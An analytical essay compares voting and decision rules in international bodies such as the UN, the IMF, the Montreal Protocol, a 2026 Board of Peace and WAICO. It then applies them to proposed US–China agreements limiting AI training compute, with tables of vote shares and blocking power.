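The UN Charter treats states as legally equal, much as a court treats citizens, so it seems natural to give each one vote. Equal votes also need no formula, which avoids the disputes members have over the one at the IMF. The objection is that states are very unequal in other ways. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) notes that India has 50,000 citizens for every citizen of Palau, and that Japan paid 1,600 times as much as Bangladesh towards the UN's regular budget, yet each has one vote. Two thirds of the UN's members could in principle represent only about 8% of the world's people.

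Weighting votes by population would treat people, rather than states, as equals. But governments, including unelected ones, would cast the votes, and the seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have just over half the world's people.

The practical argument for weighting votes by contribution is that governments will provide less money if others decide how to spend it. But wealth is a poor reason to let one state rule another. Borrowers from the IMF are also bound by the conditions on its loans, and the interest they pay has covered much of the Fund's running costs.

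People can cite a state's responsibility for a harm to argue for or against giving it more votes. The 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol gave the largest consumers of CFCs the most influence, which makes sense if the states that have to make the cuts should have the most say over them. Developing countries have usually argued that the states that caused a problem owe larger cuts and financial help and have no claim to extra votes, which implies that the 1987 rule rewarded countries for polluting.

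The next table gives approximate shares of the vote for four countries under each principle, taking climate change as the harm.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | India | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | Under 0.001% |
| Payments to the UN regular budget, 2025–27 | 22% | 20% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Fossil-fuel CO2 emitted since 1750 | 24% | 15% | 3.5% | Under 0.001% |

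India's share of votes is about 35 times larger under population weights than under equal voting, while China does well under every kind of weighting. Of these rules, only equal voting gives Nauru any real influence. Governments therefore tend to see the rules that favor them as fair, although that does not make their arguments wrong.

*Reconciling Power and Equality* proposes voting "by count and account", a double majority in which a decision must win both a majority of members and a majority of contributions. The paper defends the method partly for its symbolism, on the grounds that people who carry out a decision are more likely to think it legitimate if the voting method reflects how they see their group. If so, the developing countries' separate majority under the Montreal Protocol may still have some value to them, although it no longer adds to their blocking power.

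### What people say in survey experiments

Dellmuth and colleagues tested their categories in a survey experiment in four countries in different regions, about organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate change. Democratic, technocratic and fair qualities of both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people thought an organisation was. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies. An organisation therefore cannot count on good results to make up entirely for a procedure people dislike, or the other way round.

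Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, asked more directly about rules. They surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the features of the institutions they describe and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. The versions of the UN differed in nine ways, including how much authority it had and who was represented in it. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. They also liked the idea of bodies that represent citizens more directly, but their views of a reform depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.

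The last finding is the most relevant to voting rules because it suggests that publics, like governments, judge those rules partly by self-interest. But three of the six countries surveyed have a Security Council veto and none is African, so the survey gives only a partial picture of opinion in states without blocking power.

These experiments also tell people about features that most would not otherwise know, such as how the IMF distributes votes. The answers therefore show what people would think if they knew the rules, and a government may behave differently. Politicians, officials and other elites do seem to apply standards similar to the public's, since those who are more satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an organisation is tend to consider it more legitimate. But that is a correlation, and people who already like an organisation may also describe its procedures more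 favourably.

### Protests, rival banks and empty chairs

The Group of 24, which developing countries formed in 1971 to coordinate their positions at the IMF and the World Bank, has long demanded a larger share of votes. It objects both to the voting rule and to its results, such as strict conditions on loans. Its members have mostly protested without leaving the Fund, since a country that leaves loses access to its loans. They have won some concessions. In November 2024, for example, the Fund gave sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on its Executive Board, though this did not change any country's share of the votes.

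After the financial crisis of 1997–98, East Asian governments that resented the IMF's conditions built up their own reserves and agreed to lend to one another under the Chiang Mai Initiative. The pool they later created weights votes largely by contribution, so unequal votes may not have been their main grievance. Members can borrow only part of their allowance unless they also have an IMF programme.

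Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank in 2014 with equal capital and equal votes, and none of them has a veto. But the bank's charter guarantees the founders at least 55% of the votes between them and limits any later member to 7%. China also kept an advantage at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds a blocking minority. The founders of these banks objected much more to their own place in the older institutions than to unequal votes.

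African claims to seats on the Security Council are more clearly a demand for equal status. The African Union's common position, the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, is that Africa should have at least two permanent seats, with all the privileges of the present ones, and five elected seats. In September 2024 the United States supported two permanent African seats, but without the veto. Africa would then have a permanent voice but a lower status than the five existing permanent members.

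States often complain about an international body's voting rule but have very rarely left because of it, partly because a weak state usually gains little by leaving. In January 1965 Indonesia announced that it was leaving the UN, but its reason was Malaysia's election to the Security Council, and it returned the next year. African governments' defiance over Libya may have worked because they needed to resist only one decision and could do it together.

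### The Board of Peace

The Board of Peace, which President Trump set up in January 2026, gives one person more formal power than any other body described so far does. The Security Council had welcomed such a board in Resolution 2803 of November 2025, as part of the American plan to end the war in Gaza. Moitra (2026), in *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, points out that the resolution provided only for a transitional body for Gaza, whereas the charter suggests a much broader scope.

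In *Full text*, Magid of The Times of Israel reproduced the charter that came with the invitations. It names Trump as chairman and makes him separately the representative of the United States. His powers as chairman include the following:

- He alone invites states to join, and he decides whether to renew their three-year terms. The time limit does not apply to states that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year.
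- He can expel a member unless two thirds of the members vote to stop him.
- Each member has one vote, and a majority decides, but every decision needs his approval. He can also break ties.
- He approves the agenda, chooses the members of the Executive Board, can remove them and can veto their decisions at any time.
- He has the final say on what the charter means, and no amendment takes effect without him.
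- He chooses his own successor. Otherwise he leaves the post only by resigning or if the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapable.

The Board of Peace dissolves whenever its chairman considers it appropriate, and at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it. The charter lets members vote on setting up subsidiary bodies, but gives the chairman "exclusive authority" to create, change or dissolve them. Jurist's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026) calls the member states "perfunctory".

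The measures of voting power used for the Security Council give some idea of the difference. The Board of Peace's own list of September 2026 has 28 members. Suppose they all vote at random and the chairman, who also votes as the American representative, approves whatever he votes for. A proposal then needs his support and that of 13 of the other 27, since he breaks a tie.

| | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action |
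|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 100% | 48% |
| Any other member | 11% | 5% |
| Permanent member of the Security Council | 100% | 2.7% |

Like a permanent member, the chairman can block any proposal, but he could also pass nearly half of the proposals that would otherwise fail. The figures exclude his control over the agenda and the membership.

Members do not risk much by joining, however. The Board has no jurisdiction on their territory, cannot make them take part in a mission, and relies on voluntary funding. They can leave at once by giving written notice. The Board therefore does not make delegated decisions that bind its members. It was meant to have authority over people in Gaza, but Palestine has no seat.

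#### Who joined, who refused and why

An American official had predicted that about 35 countries would attend the Board of Peace signing in Davos on 22 January, but *What is Trump’s ‘Board of Peace’ and who is joining?* (Regan and Fox, 2026) reports that fewer than 20 came. *Countries React to Invitations to Join the Board of Peace* (Kolarz, 2026) records how countries had responded as of 10 February.

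| Reaction | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27 | Egypt, Indonesia, Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |
| Had not decided | 20 | Brazil, China, Italy, Poland, Russia |
| Refused | 11 | Britain, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway |
| Had its invitation withdrawn | 1 | Canada |

Few of the governments that refused or hesitated gave the voting rule as a public reason. Kolarz writes that Belgium and Cyprus, both undecided, had more or less openly expressed reservations about Trump's dominant role. France worried about weakening the UN, and Spain and Slovenia about disrupting the international order. Germany and New Zealand thought they could add little. Britain and Ireland objected to sitting with Russia, and according to Al-Monitor (2026), Ukraine's president also said this would be very hard.

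Euronews (2026) reported that Norway wanted more talks with Washington about the "number of questions" the proposal raised. A Norwegian official quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Norway refuses to join Trump's "Board of Peace"* (2026) called joining "entirely impossible" for countries that build their foreign policy on the UN and international law. These arguments about the UN are partly about voting rules, because moving decisions from the Security Council to the Board would give every state except the United States less say, including Britain and France, which would lose their vetoes.

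Most of the reasons for joining were unrelated to legitimacy. Vietnam wanted good relations with Washington, and Pakistan feared losing aid. Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Uzbekistan hoped to depend less on Russia and China. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey were already involved in the Gaza talks and wanted to influence what happened there. After France declined, Trump threatened high tariffs on French wine, so other governments could see that refusing might be expensive.

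Indonesia's membership illustrates how fragile this sort of acceptance can be. *Kemlu Ungkap Alasan RI Gabung Board of Peace* (Sari, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the foreign ministry still defended taking part as an effort to help the Palestinians, despite criticism from Amnesty International. A month later, The Jakarta Post's *Time to exit Trump's BoP* (2026) urged President Prabowo Subianto to withdraw, arguing that he need no longer fear retaliation now that Trump's party had lost heavily in the midterm elections. This is one newspaper's opinion, and Indonesia had not left at that point, but a member that stays out of fear may leave once the fear passes.

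The clearest evidence about the Board's mandate comes from governments that backed the Gaza plan but not the charter. Britain, France and Slovenia all voted for Resolution 2803, which gave the Board a mandate for Gaza until the end of 2027, but refused to join the Board two months later. Trump was to chair it under both the resolution and the charter. Portugal and the European Union's leaders were willing to cooperate or join if the Board kept to the resolution. However, voting for a resolution commits a government to less than membership does, and European governments were also in a dispute with Washington over Greenland that January.

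The results so far have not won over the doubters. A rule that lets one person decide everything inside a body does not make outsiders obey it. ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026) reports that the Board told the Security Council in November that Israel had not let the Board's civil administration start work in Gaza. The Board said the resulting delays had also held up an international force. It asked the Council to press both sides to carry out the plan, even though Trump had said the Board "might" replace the UN.

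### What has made unequal rules tolerable

Weaker states have lived with unequal rules for decades in the Security Council and the IMF. Some features of these and other bodies seem to have made that easier. The evidence is rough because most bodies have several of these features at once, and some states may have stayed only because they had no better alternative.

Blocking power for the weaker group matters most when its members are willing to use it. At the IMF's meetings in Madrid in October 1994, the large industrial countries proposed creating SDR 16 billion, mainly for newer members that had missed earlier allocations. Developing countries wanted a larger allocation for everyone. Together they held far more than the 15% of votes needed to block the plan, and they blocked it. A compromise in 1997 gave them a better offer of about SDR 21 billion, but it needed an amendment that took effect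 only in 2009, after the United States accepted it.

*Money and technology* compensate states for accepting costly duties. Industrial countries agreed to pay $965 million for 2024–26 into the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol. The Board of Peace instead requires payment from members that want to avoid the three-year limit. A government may comply because it is paid while still thinking the rule is unfair, so payments are weak evidence of legitimacy.

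*A limited mandate* reduces what a state can lose by being outvoted. It also limits what the body can do when a problem changes, so powerful states may want a wide mandate while others want a narrow one, as happened with the Board of Peace.

*Duties to explain* have had more effect where someone could act on a poor explanation. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's list of suspected al-Qaida supporters, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence against him. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, but any member of the sanctions committee could still block a removal by objecting. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all fifteen members reject it or one of them refers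 the question to the full Council. The threat that European states would stop complying probably achieved more than the General Assembly's debates on the veto have, because a state that explains itself badly in those debates faces no consequence.

*Review dates* let states accept a rule without accepting it forever, but only if the reviews take place and can lead to change. The founders of the UN offered the smaller states a conference to review the Charter. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it has never done so. The IMF's five-yearly quota reviews do take place, but they often end without a change in quota shares.

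An end date works better because the default then favours the states that want sanctions lifted. The Council began to set time limits after its experience with Libya and Iraq, where one or two permanent members could keep sanctions in place despite wide opposition. The arms embargo it imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000 lapsed after twelve months because the Council did not renew it. But a permanent member can also end a useful measure by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

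## Decision rules in proposals for a US–China AI agreement

The most detailed texts for an international limit on AI training come from researchers, not governments. Two of them appeared about two months apart in autumn 2025, and they differ greatly in how much power they would give the United States and China. The earlier is a draft treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The later is the agreement by Scher and colleagues of the institute's technical governance team. Both start from the view that an AI system far more capable than people would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods.

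### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The draft treaty of September 2025 would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and adopt the budget. Below the conference, a council of 15 would oversee the agency's technical staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms, balancing the world's regions.

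None of the council's fifteen members would have a veto. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority. If every member voted, eight votes would be enough, so the ten elected members could lower the compute threshold even if all five permanent members objected. The permanent seats therefore resemble the designated seats at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The conference could revise the treaty's annexes only if the council recommended it, which would stop a majority of small states from rewriting the technical rules on their own.

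The agreement proposed in November 2025 has a council of two members, the United States and China. Any new action needs consensus, and either member can veto any decision by the technical staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. Other parties have no vote, but the council can invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information.

| | Draft treaty, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
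|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | United States and China |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority, if consensus fails | Consensus |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing the head of the technical staff | Two thirds | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change to the threshold | Majority, after 30 days | Both members, after 30 days |
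| Who pays the regular budget | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members only |

Scher and colleagues want decision-making power to match the "underlying geopolitical realities". Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and they think no agreement could work without both. They also argue that a treaty can adapt faster when fewer states must consent to changes. They leave the council's eventual membership to negotiators, and note that countries such as the other permanent members of the Security Council will join only if the agreement serves their interests.

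The proposal's estimates show why two members are not enough to carry out the agreement. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to bind nearly every state, although only two would vote on its limits.

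The commentary on the draft compares the council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections. The comparison is loose, because that board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority. The American–Soviet missile treaties, which the commentary also cites, are a closer match because each party verified the other's compliance and neither could outvote the other.

The two texts differ most on *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice visits to a site where a party suspects cheating. Both cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The September draft requires a majority to vote in favour. The November agreement requires both council members to approve, so if the general rule on consensus applies, the United States could block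 an inspection of an American data centre and China could block one in China. The two governments would then depend on their own intelligence agencies, which are expected to run parallel checks under the agreement anyway.

### How the threshold would change

The November agreement sets three limits on training. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. Training above 10^22 FLOP needs permission and monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft as guesses and expect many to need more study.

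Research cited in the proposal found that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations would match one that had needed 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, one invention, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, accounted for a 7.2-fold reduction. The agreement would ban research that makes training much more efficient, so how often the council needed to cut the limits would depend on how well that ban worked.

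There are two ways to change a limit. Under the ordinary procedure, the Technical Body's Director-General proposes a new number, which any council member can veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the body may update most definitions "subject to Executive Council veto". On that reading, a change stands if the United States and China do nothing.

Under the emergency procedure, the Director-General can change a limit at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, which requires both members to agree.

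Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that makes training ten times more efficient. On 1 March the Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and the new limit applies in every member state that day. If China or the United States has not agreed by the end of the month, the old limit returns, even though the new method is still available to everyone. An emergency change like this one therefore lapses if the two countries do not respond, while an ordinary change stays in force.

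The text gives each council member a general veto over the Technical Body's decisions, so a member might be able to cancel an emergency change on its first day, which would defeat the purpose of the 30 days. The clause also does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again on the 31st day, and doing so repeatedly could keep in force a limit that one of the two powers opposed.

That makes the choice of Director-General important. The two members jointly appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and the council can remove them. If removal requires consensus, neither power could dismiss a Director-General whom the other wanted to keep. Both governments would have reason to choose someone cautious, and either could leave the post vacant by refusing every candidate.

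The September draft has the same 30-day power, but a majority of the council could make the change last. A permanent member that disliked the new limit would need at least seven other members to vote with it to be sure of stopping it.

### Permission for other countries' training runs

The agreement's most intrusive rule for other states applies to training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A state must report such a run in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be present at the site and approve the run in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes.

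A training run of 10^22 FLOP is small by commercial standards. It would take about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A university in São Paulo could therefore need written permission from both an American and a Chinese official to train a model for a research project. Brazil would have no vote on the rule, on the list of permitted training methods that the inspectors apply, or on the choice of Director-General.

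The rule would give the United States and China the same veto over individual projects in each other's territory. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a medium-sized model in Texas, and the Chinese government would have to let an American inspector stop a run in Shanghai. Neither state gives a rival such a veto over its civilian research today, but each might accept it in exchange for the same power over the other.

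The Technical Body may make exceptions to the procedure for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe, and may let them exceed the 10^24 limit under its supervision. Either council member could veto an exception. The body can also order a pause if a run shows worrying capabilities.

Scher and colleagues justify the monitoring as a way to learn what models of this size can do, so that the body can adjust the limits. That is a reason to have inspectors, but it doesn't explain why they should represent only two countries. A technical staff recruited from many states, as at the International Atomic Energy Agency, could collect the same information. The more likely reason for the rule is that neither power would trust anyone else to check its rival.

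### New members, amendments and exit

The council can admit more members. Scher and colleagues expect candidates to be states with significant power or special influence over AI development. The Netherlands is an obvious example, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Admission would require consensus, so the United States and China could each keep out the other's allies. Each new member would gain the same veto, which gives the existing members a reason to admit few.

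A third member would not automatically get an inspector. The clause on training runs names the United States and China, not the members of the council, so if India joined, it would still need American and Chinese signatures for its own runs. Changing this would probably take an amendment.

Taiwan is a harder case because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept Taiwan as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan follows the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party to it and accepts international inspections under an agreement that also involves the United States. Taiwan would then have some of the heaviest duties under the AI agreement but no formal say over them.

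Fundamental changes would need an amendment approved by consensus in the council. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years, an idea MIRI says comes from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Parties outside the council could complain at these conferences, but they could not change the agreement's text there if only the council can approve amendments.

A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year the Technical Body and the council may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and it must cooperate. Outside the agreement it would face export controls on chips and the equipment to make them. Members could also impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facilities it was using. The Montreal Protocol discouraged states from staying out by restricting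 trade in a few chemicals, whereas this agreement would restrict non-members' access to the hardware for a general-purpose technology and permit the use of force against them.

These provisions would work much better against a middle-sized state than against the two council members. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would remain on the council for a year and could veto steps aimed at its own data centres, unless the final text excluded a departing member from the vote. Either member could also veto a council ruling that it had violated the agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 tried to avoid this problem by removing the veto on punishment. The AI agreement instead lets each state act on its own evidence, and the council judges afterwards whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. Because the council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an attack by one of its members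 without that member's agreement.

Between the United States and China, the agreement resembles a bilateral arms-control treaty, since each can watch the other and its main remedy if the other cheats is to stop complying itself. For other countries, it is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with two recognised powers instead of five and without the majority votes of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

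### Keys held by states

Several researchers have proposed building the rules into AI chips. A *hardware-enabled guarantee* is a secure component that checks what a chip is doing and blocks work that breaks a set of rules, such as a training run above the limit. Changing the rules requires sending the chip an update with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Voting power over the rules would therefore depend on who holds the keys.

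One option is to name the states that must approve an update. If the chip accepts an update only with valid signatures from both the United States and China, each has a veto, and no legal argument or diplomatic pressure can replace a missing signature. Another option is a *k of n* rule, under which the chip accepts an update once any k of the n keyholders have signed it. With seven keyholders and k set at five, the update would still take effect no matter which two states refused. Designers can also combine the two, for instance by requiring the American and Chinese signatures plus any three of the other five.

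The choice affects security as well as politics. If every key must sign, losing a single key would make it impossible to update the rules again. Requiring fewer signatures avoids that risk, but a thief or a small alliance then needs fewer keys to take control of every chip. If five of seven keys are required, the rules can still be updated after two keys are lost, and a thief with four keys cannot change them.

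In a 2025 report on the international uses of such chips, Onni Aarne and James Petrie consider both approaches and expect major states to seek a veto over updates. A state that loses an ordinary vote can delay, interpret the decision narrowly or ignore it, as African governments did with the flight ban on Libya. It cannot do this if the chips in its own data centres enforce the new rule. In the worst case, a coalition with enough keys could sign an update that disabled a rival's computers.

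The better the enforcement, the more protection a powerful state is likely to demand in the voting rule. Weaker states might draw the opposite conclusion. A k of n rule would protect them from a decision by two powers only if k were high or the group included states they trusted, and most countries would hold no key.

### Votes that follow investment

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, have suggested Intelsat as a model. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under American leadership, and it built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Members held votes in proportion to their investment in the system. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat shows how a multinational project can develop a strategically important technology and benefit both the United States and its allies more than the United States acting alone would.

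When Intelsat began, the American company Comsat held 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed a vote share 12.5 percentage points above the largest investor's, so the United States could block any of them but needed partners to pass one. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped any board member at 40% of the votes. They also tied each country's investment to its use of the satellites, and the American share fell over the following decades as other countries used them more.

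The permanent rules also gave the board two ways to adopt an important decision. The first required at least four members with two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block it alone. The second required the votes of all but three members, regardless of how much they had invested. The United States therefore needed at least three other members to join it in blocking a decision. None of the other rules described so far combines weighted voting with such a limit on the largest member's power to block.

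The Intelsat model suits a project that builds something and earns money from it. Intelsat's members received a return on their investment and a service they needed. An agreement to hold back AI has no profits to share, so its investors would be paying to restrict themselves. Votes based on spending on AI chips would also favour the United States so heavily that China could block a decision only if approval required a very high threshold.

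The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat under its original American-led structure, and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its own allies. MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind a project of the United States and its partners, and a rival power's absence is less of a problem for that project. It would be a serious problem for an agreement whose main purpose is to restrain both the United States and China.

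### Two powers first, everyone first, or no binding body

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree first and others to join later. They think nearly all other states would follow because of the two countries' influence and because members would get security and access to AI computing for permitted uses. They propose sanctions where that is not enough. MIRI proposes reaching a treaty in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by negotiated limits and then a treaty that other countries could join.

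UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes the opposite view of who should decide. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said every nation needs a seat at the table.

The best-known figure for this argument comes from the September 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Only the members of the Group of Seven had taken part in all of them. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had taken part in none, and most of these were in the global South.

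The count measures presence in talks that mostly produced non-binding statements, so exclusion had little legal effect on the states left out. A state can also join a declaration it did not help shape. Even so, the count helps show how far a two-member council would go in excluding states. Such a council would leave 191 UN members without a vote on rules that would bind any of them that joined.

The practical case for including more states early is that the limits depend on their cooperation. Under the agreement, every government has to find all clusters larger than 16 H100 chips on its territory, move them to monitored sites and set up an agency to enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues rely on police, intelligence services and whistleblowers in many countries to do this. Governments that think the United States and China imposed the rules could do the work slowly or badly without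 leaving the agreement. The argument against waiting for more states is that a universal negotiation could take years, and that a universal body would probably give the two leading powers either a veto, which would renew the complaint that they are imposing the rules, or a single vote each, which they would refuse.

Some governments and experts want no binding body, at least for now. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. Unlike the United States, it did not object in principle, and it thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious.

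Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said after the US–China summit of September 2026 that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. By this reasoning, no voting rule would remove the obstacle, which is the race itself. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet, but expect leaders to find it if they understood the danger.

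### What governments have set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Neither can make binding decisions. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence without recommending policy. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limits both bodies to civilian uses of AI. A limit on training would affect civilian and military uses, since the same large model can write software for a bank or for an army.

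The United States still opposed the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. This resembles the US response to the health regulations, when it objected to a body with very limited powers because of what that body might become.

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and does not include the United States. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards and that most members are in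 Asia, Africa and Latin America.

The voting rule gives China no special position. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that a council of all members takes decisions in plenary sessions, with at least two thirds of the members present. The council decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. Magliveras expects these rules to cause some problems in the organisation's early stages. The agreement does not define the powers of the council's chairperson, presumably leaving them to the council's rules of procedure.

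WAICO had 38 founding members by November. If all of them voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 partners to block it. If only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough, which is fewer than half of the members.

China gave up little by accepting equal votes in the organisation. The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to help developing countries build up their use of AI, and none of the aims that Xinhua lists involves limits on training. As host and proposer, China can also expect influence beyond its vote. Equal votes help Beijing by supporting President Xi Jinping's claim at the launch that the organisation answers a call from the global South. Accepting them here is weak evidence that China would accept being outvoted on a compute threshold, and its record in the Security Council suggests that it would not.

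WAICO is not fully operating yet. China's legislature approved the agreement in early November 2026, making China the first founding member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

At their summit in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing welcomed it, and two days later Chinese officials called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

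The most concrete part of the plan is a channel for either government to quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Experts who spoke to VOA expected talks about notification but not about comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

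That notification threshold would be the first number on AI risk that Washington and Beijing had to agree on, although it would oblige them only to pass on information. Neither could outvote the other, so they would decide by consensus, as in the November 2025 agreement. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

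In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had established the new dialogue with China, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Besides the warning channel, he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. These plans match the early stages of MIRI's path, which come before any limit on training. The plans he described did not include advance notice of large training runs, which MIRI places at the same stage as the secure channels.

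## Five decision rules applied to one AI threshold decision

This section uses an invented body with ten members. The United States has 35 votes, China has 25, and eight other states have 5 each, for a total of 100. The body's technical staff propose lowering the compute threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Each member votes yes or no, so there are 1,024 possible voting patterns. The treaty's decision rule determines how many of those patterns lead to adoption and which members can block the proposal alone.

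### One proposal, five rules

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Who can block it | Who can be outvoted | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state council | Both powers | Either power | All eight others together | 256 (25%) |
| Weighted vote at 85% | 85 of the 100 votes | Either power, or any four others | Up to three of the eight | 93 (9.1%) |
| Both powers plus four | Both powers and any four others | Either power, or any five others | Up to four of the eight | 163 (15.9%) |
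| Six of ten, equal votes | Any six members | Any five members | Both powers, even with two others on their side | 386 (37.7%) |
| Double majority | Seven of ten, a majority of the two powers and a majority of the eight | Either power, or any four others | Up to three of the eight | 93 (9.1%) |

If both powers vote yes, the other eight can vote in 256 ways. The two-state council adopts the proposal in all of them, because the votes of the eight don't count. At least five of the eight vote yes in 93 of the 256 ways, and exactly four do in another 70, so the proposal passes in 163 under the rule that needs four of the eight.

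Exactly the same proposals pass under the weighted vote and the double majority. Under the weighted vote, the two powers hold 60 votes between them and need five more states to reach 85. The double majority also requires both powers and five of the other eight states, which together supply the seven votes it needs. It gives every state one vote, whereas the American vote is worth seven times a small member's under the weighted vote. A small member's government would probably find the double majority easier to defend at home, although it gains no power from the change.

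The weights of 35 and 25 also matter less than they seem. At 85% China has as much blocking power as the United States, since either can defeat any proposal. At 80% the weighted vote becomes identical to the rule that needs both powers and four others. At 70% it passes 256 patterns, as many as the two-state council, but China loses its veto because the United States and seven of the eight others can reach 70 votes without it. This example supports Petróczy's advice that negotiators design the threshold along with the weights. China would do better to insist on a threshold above 75% than on ten more votes.

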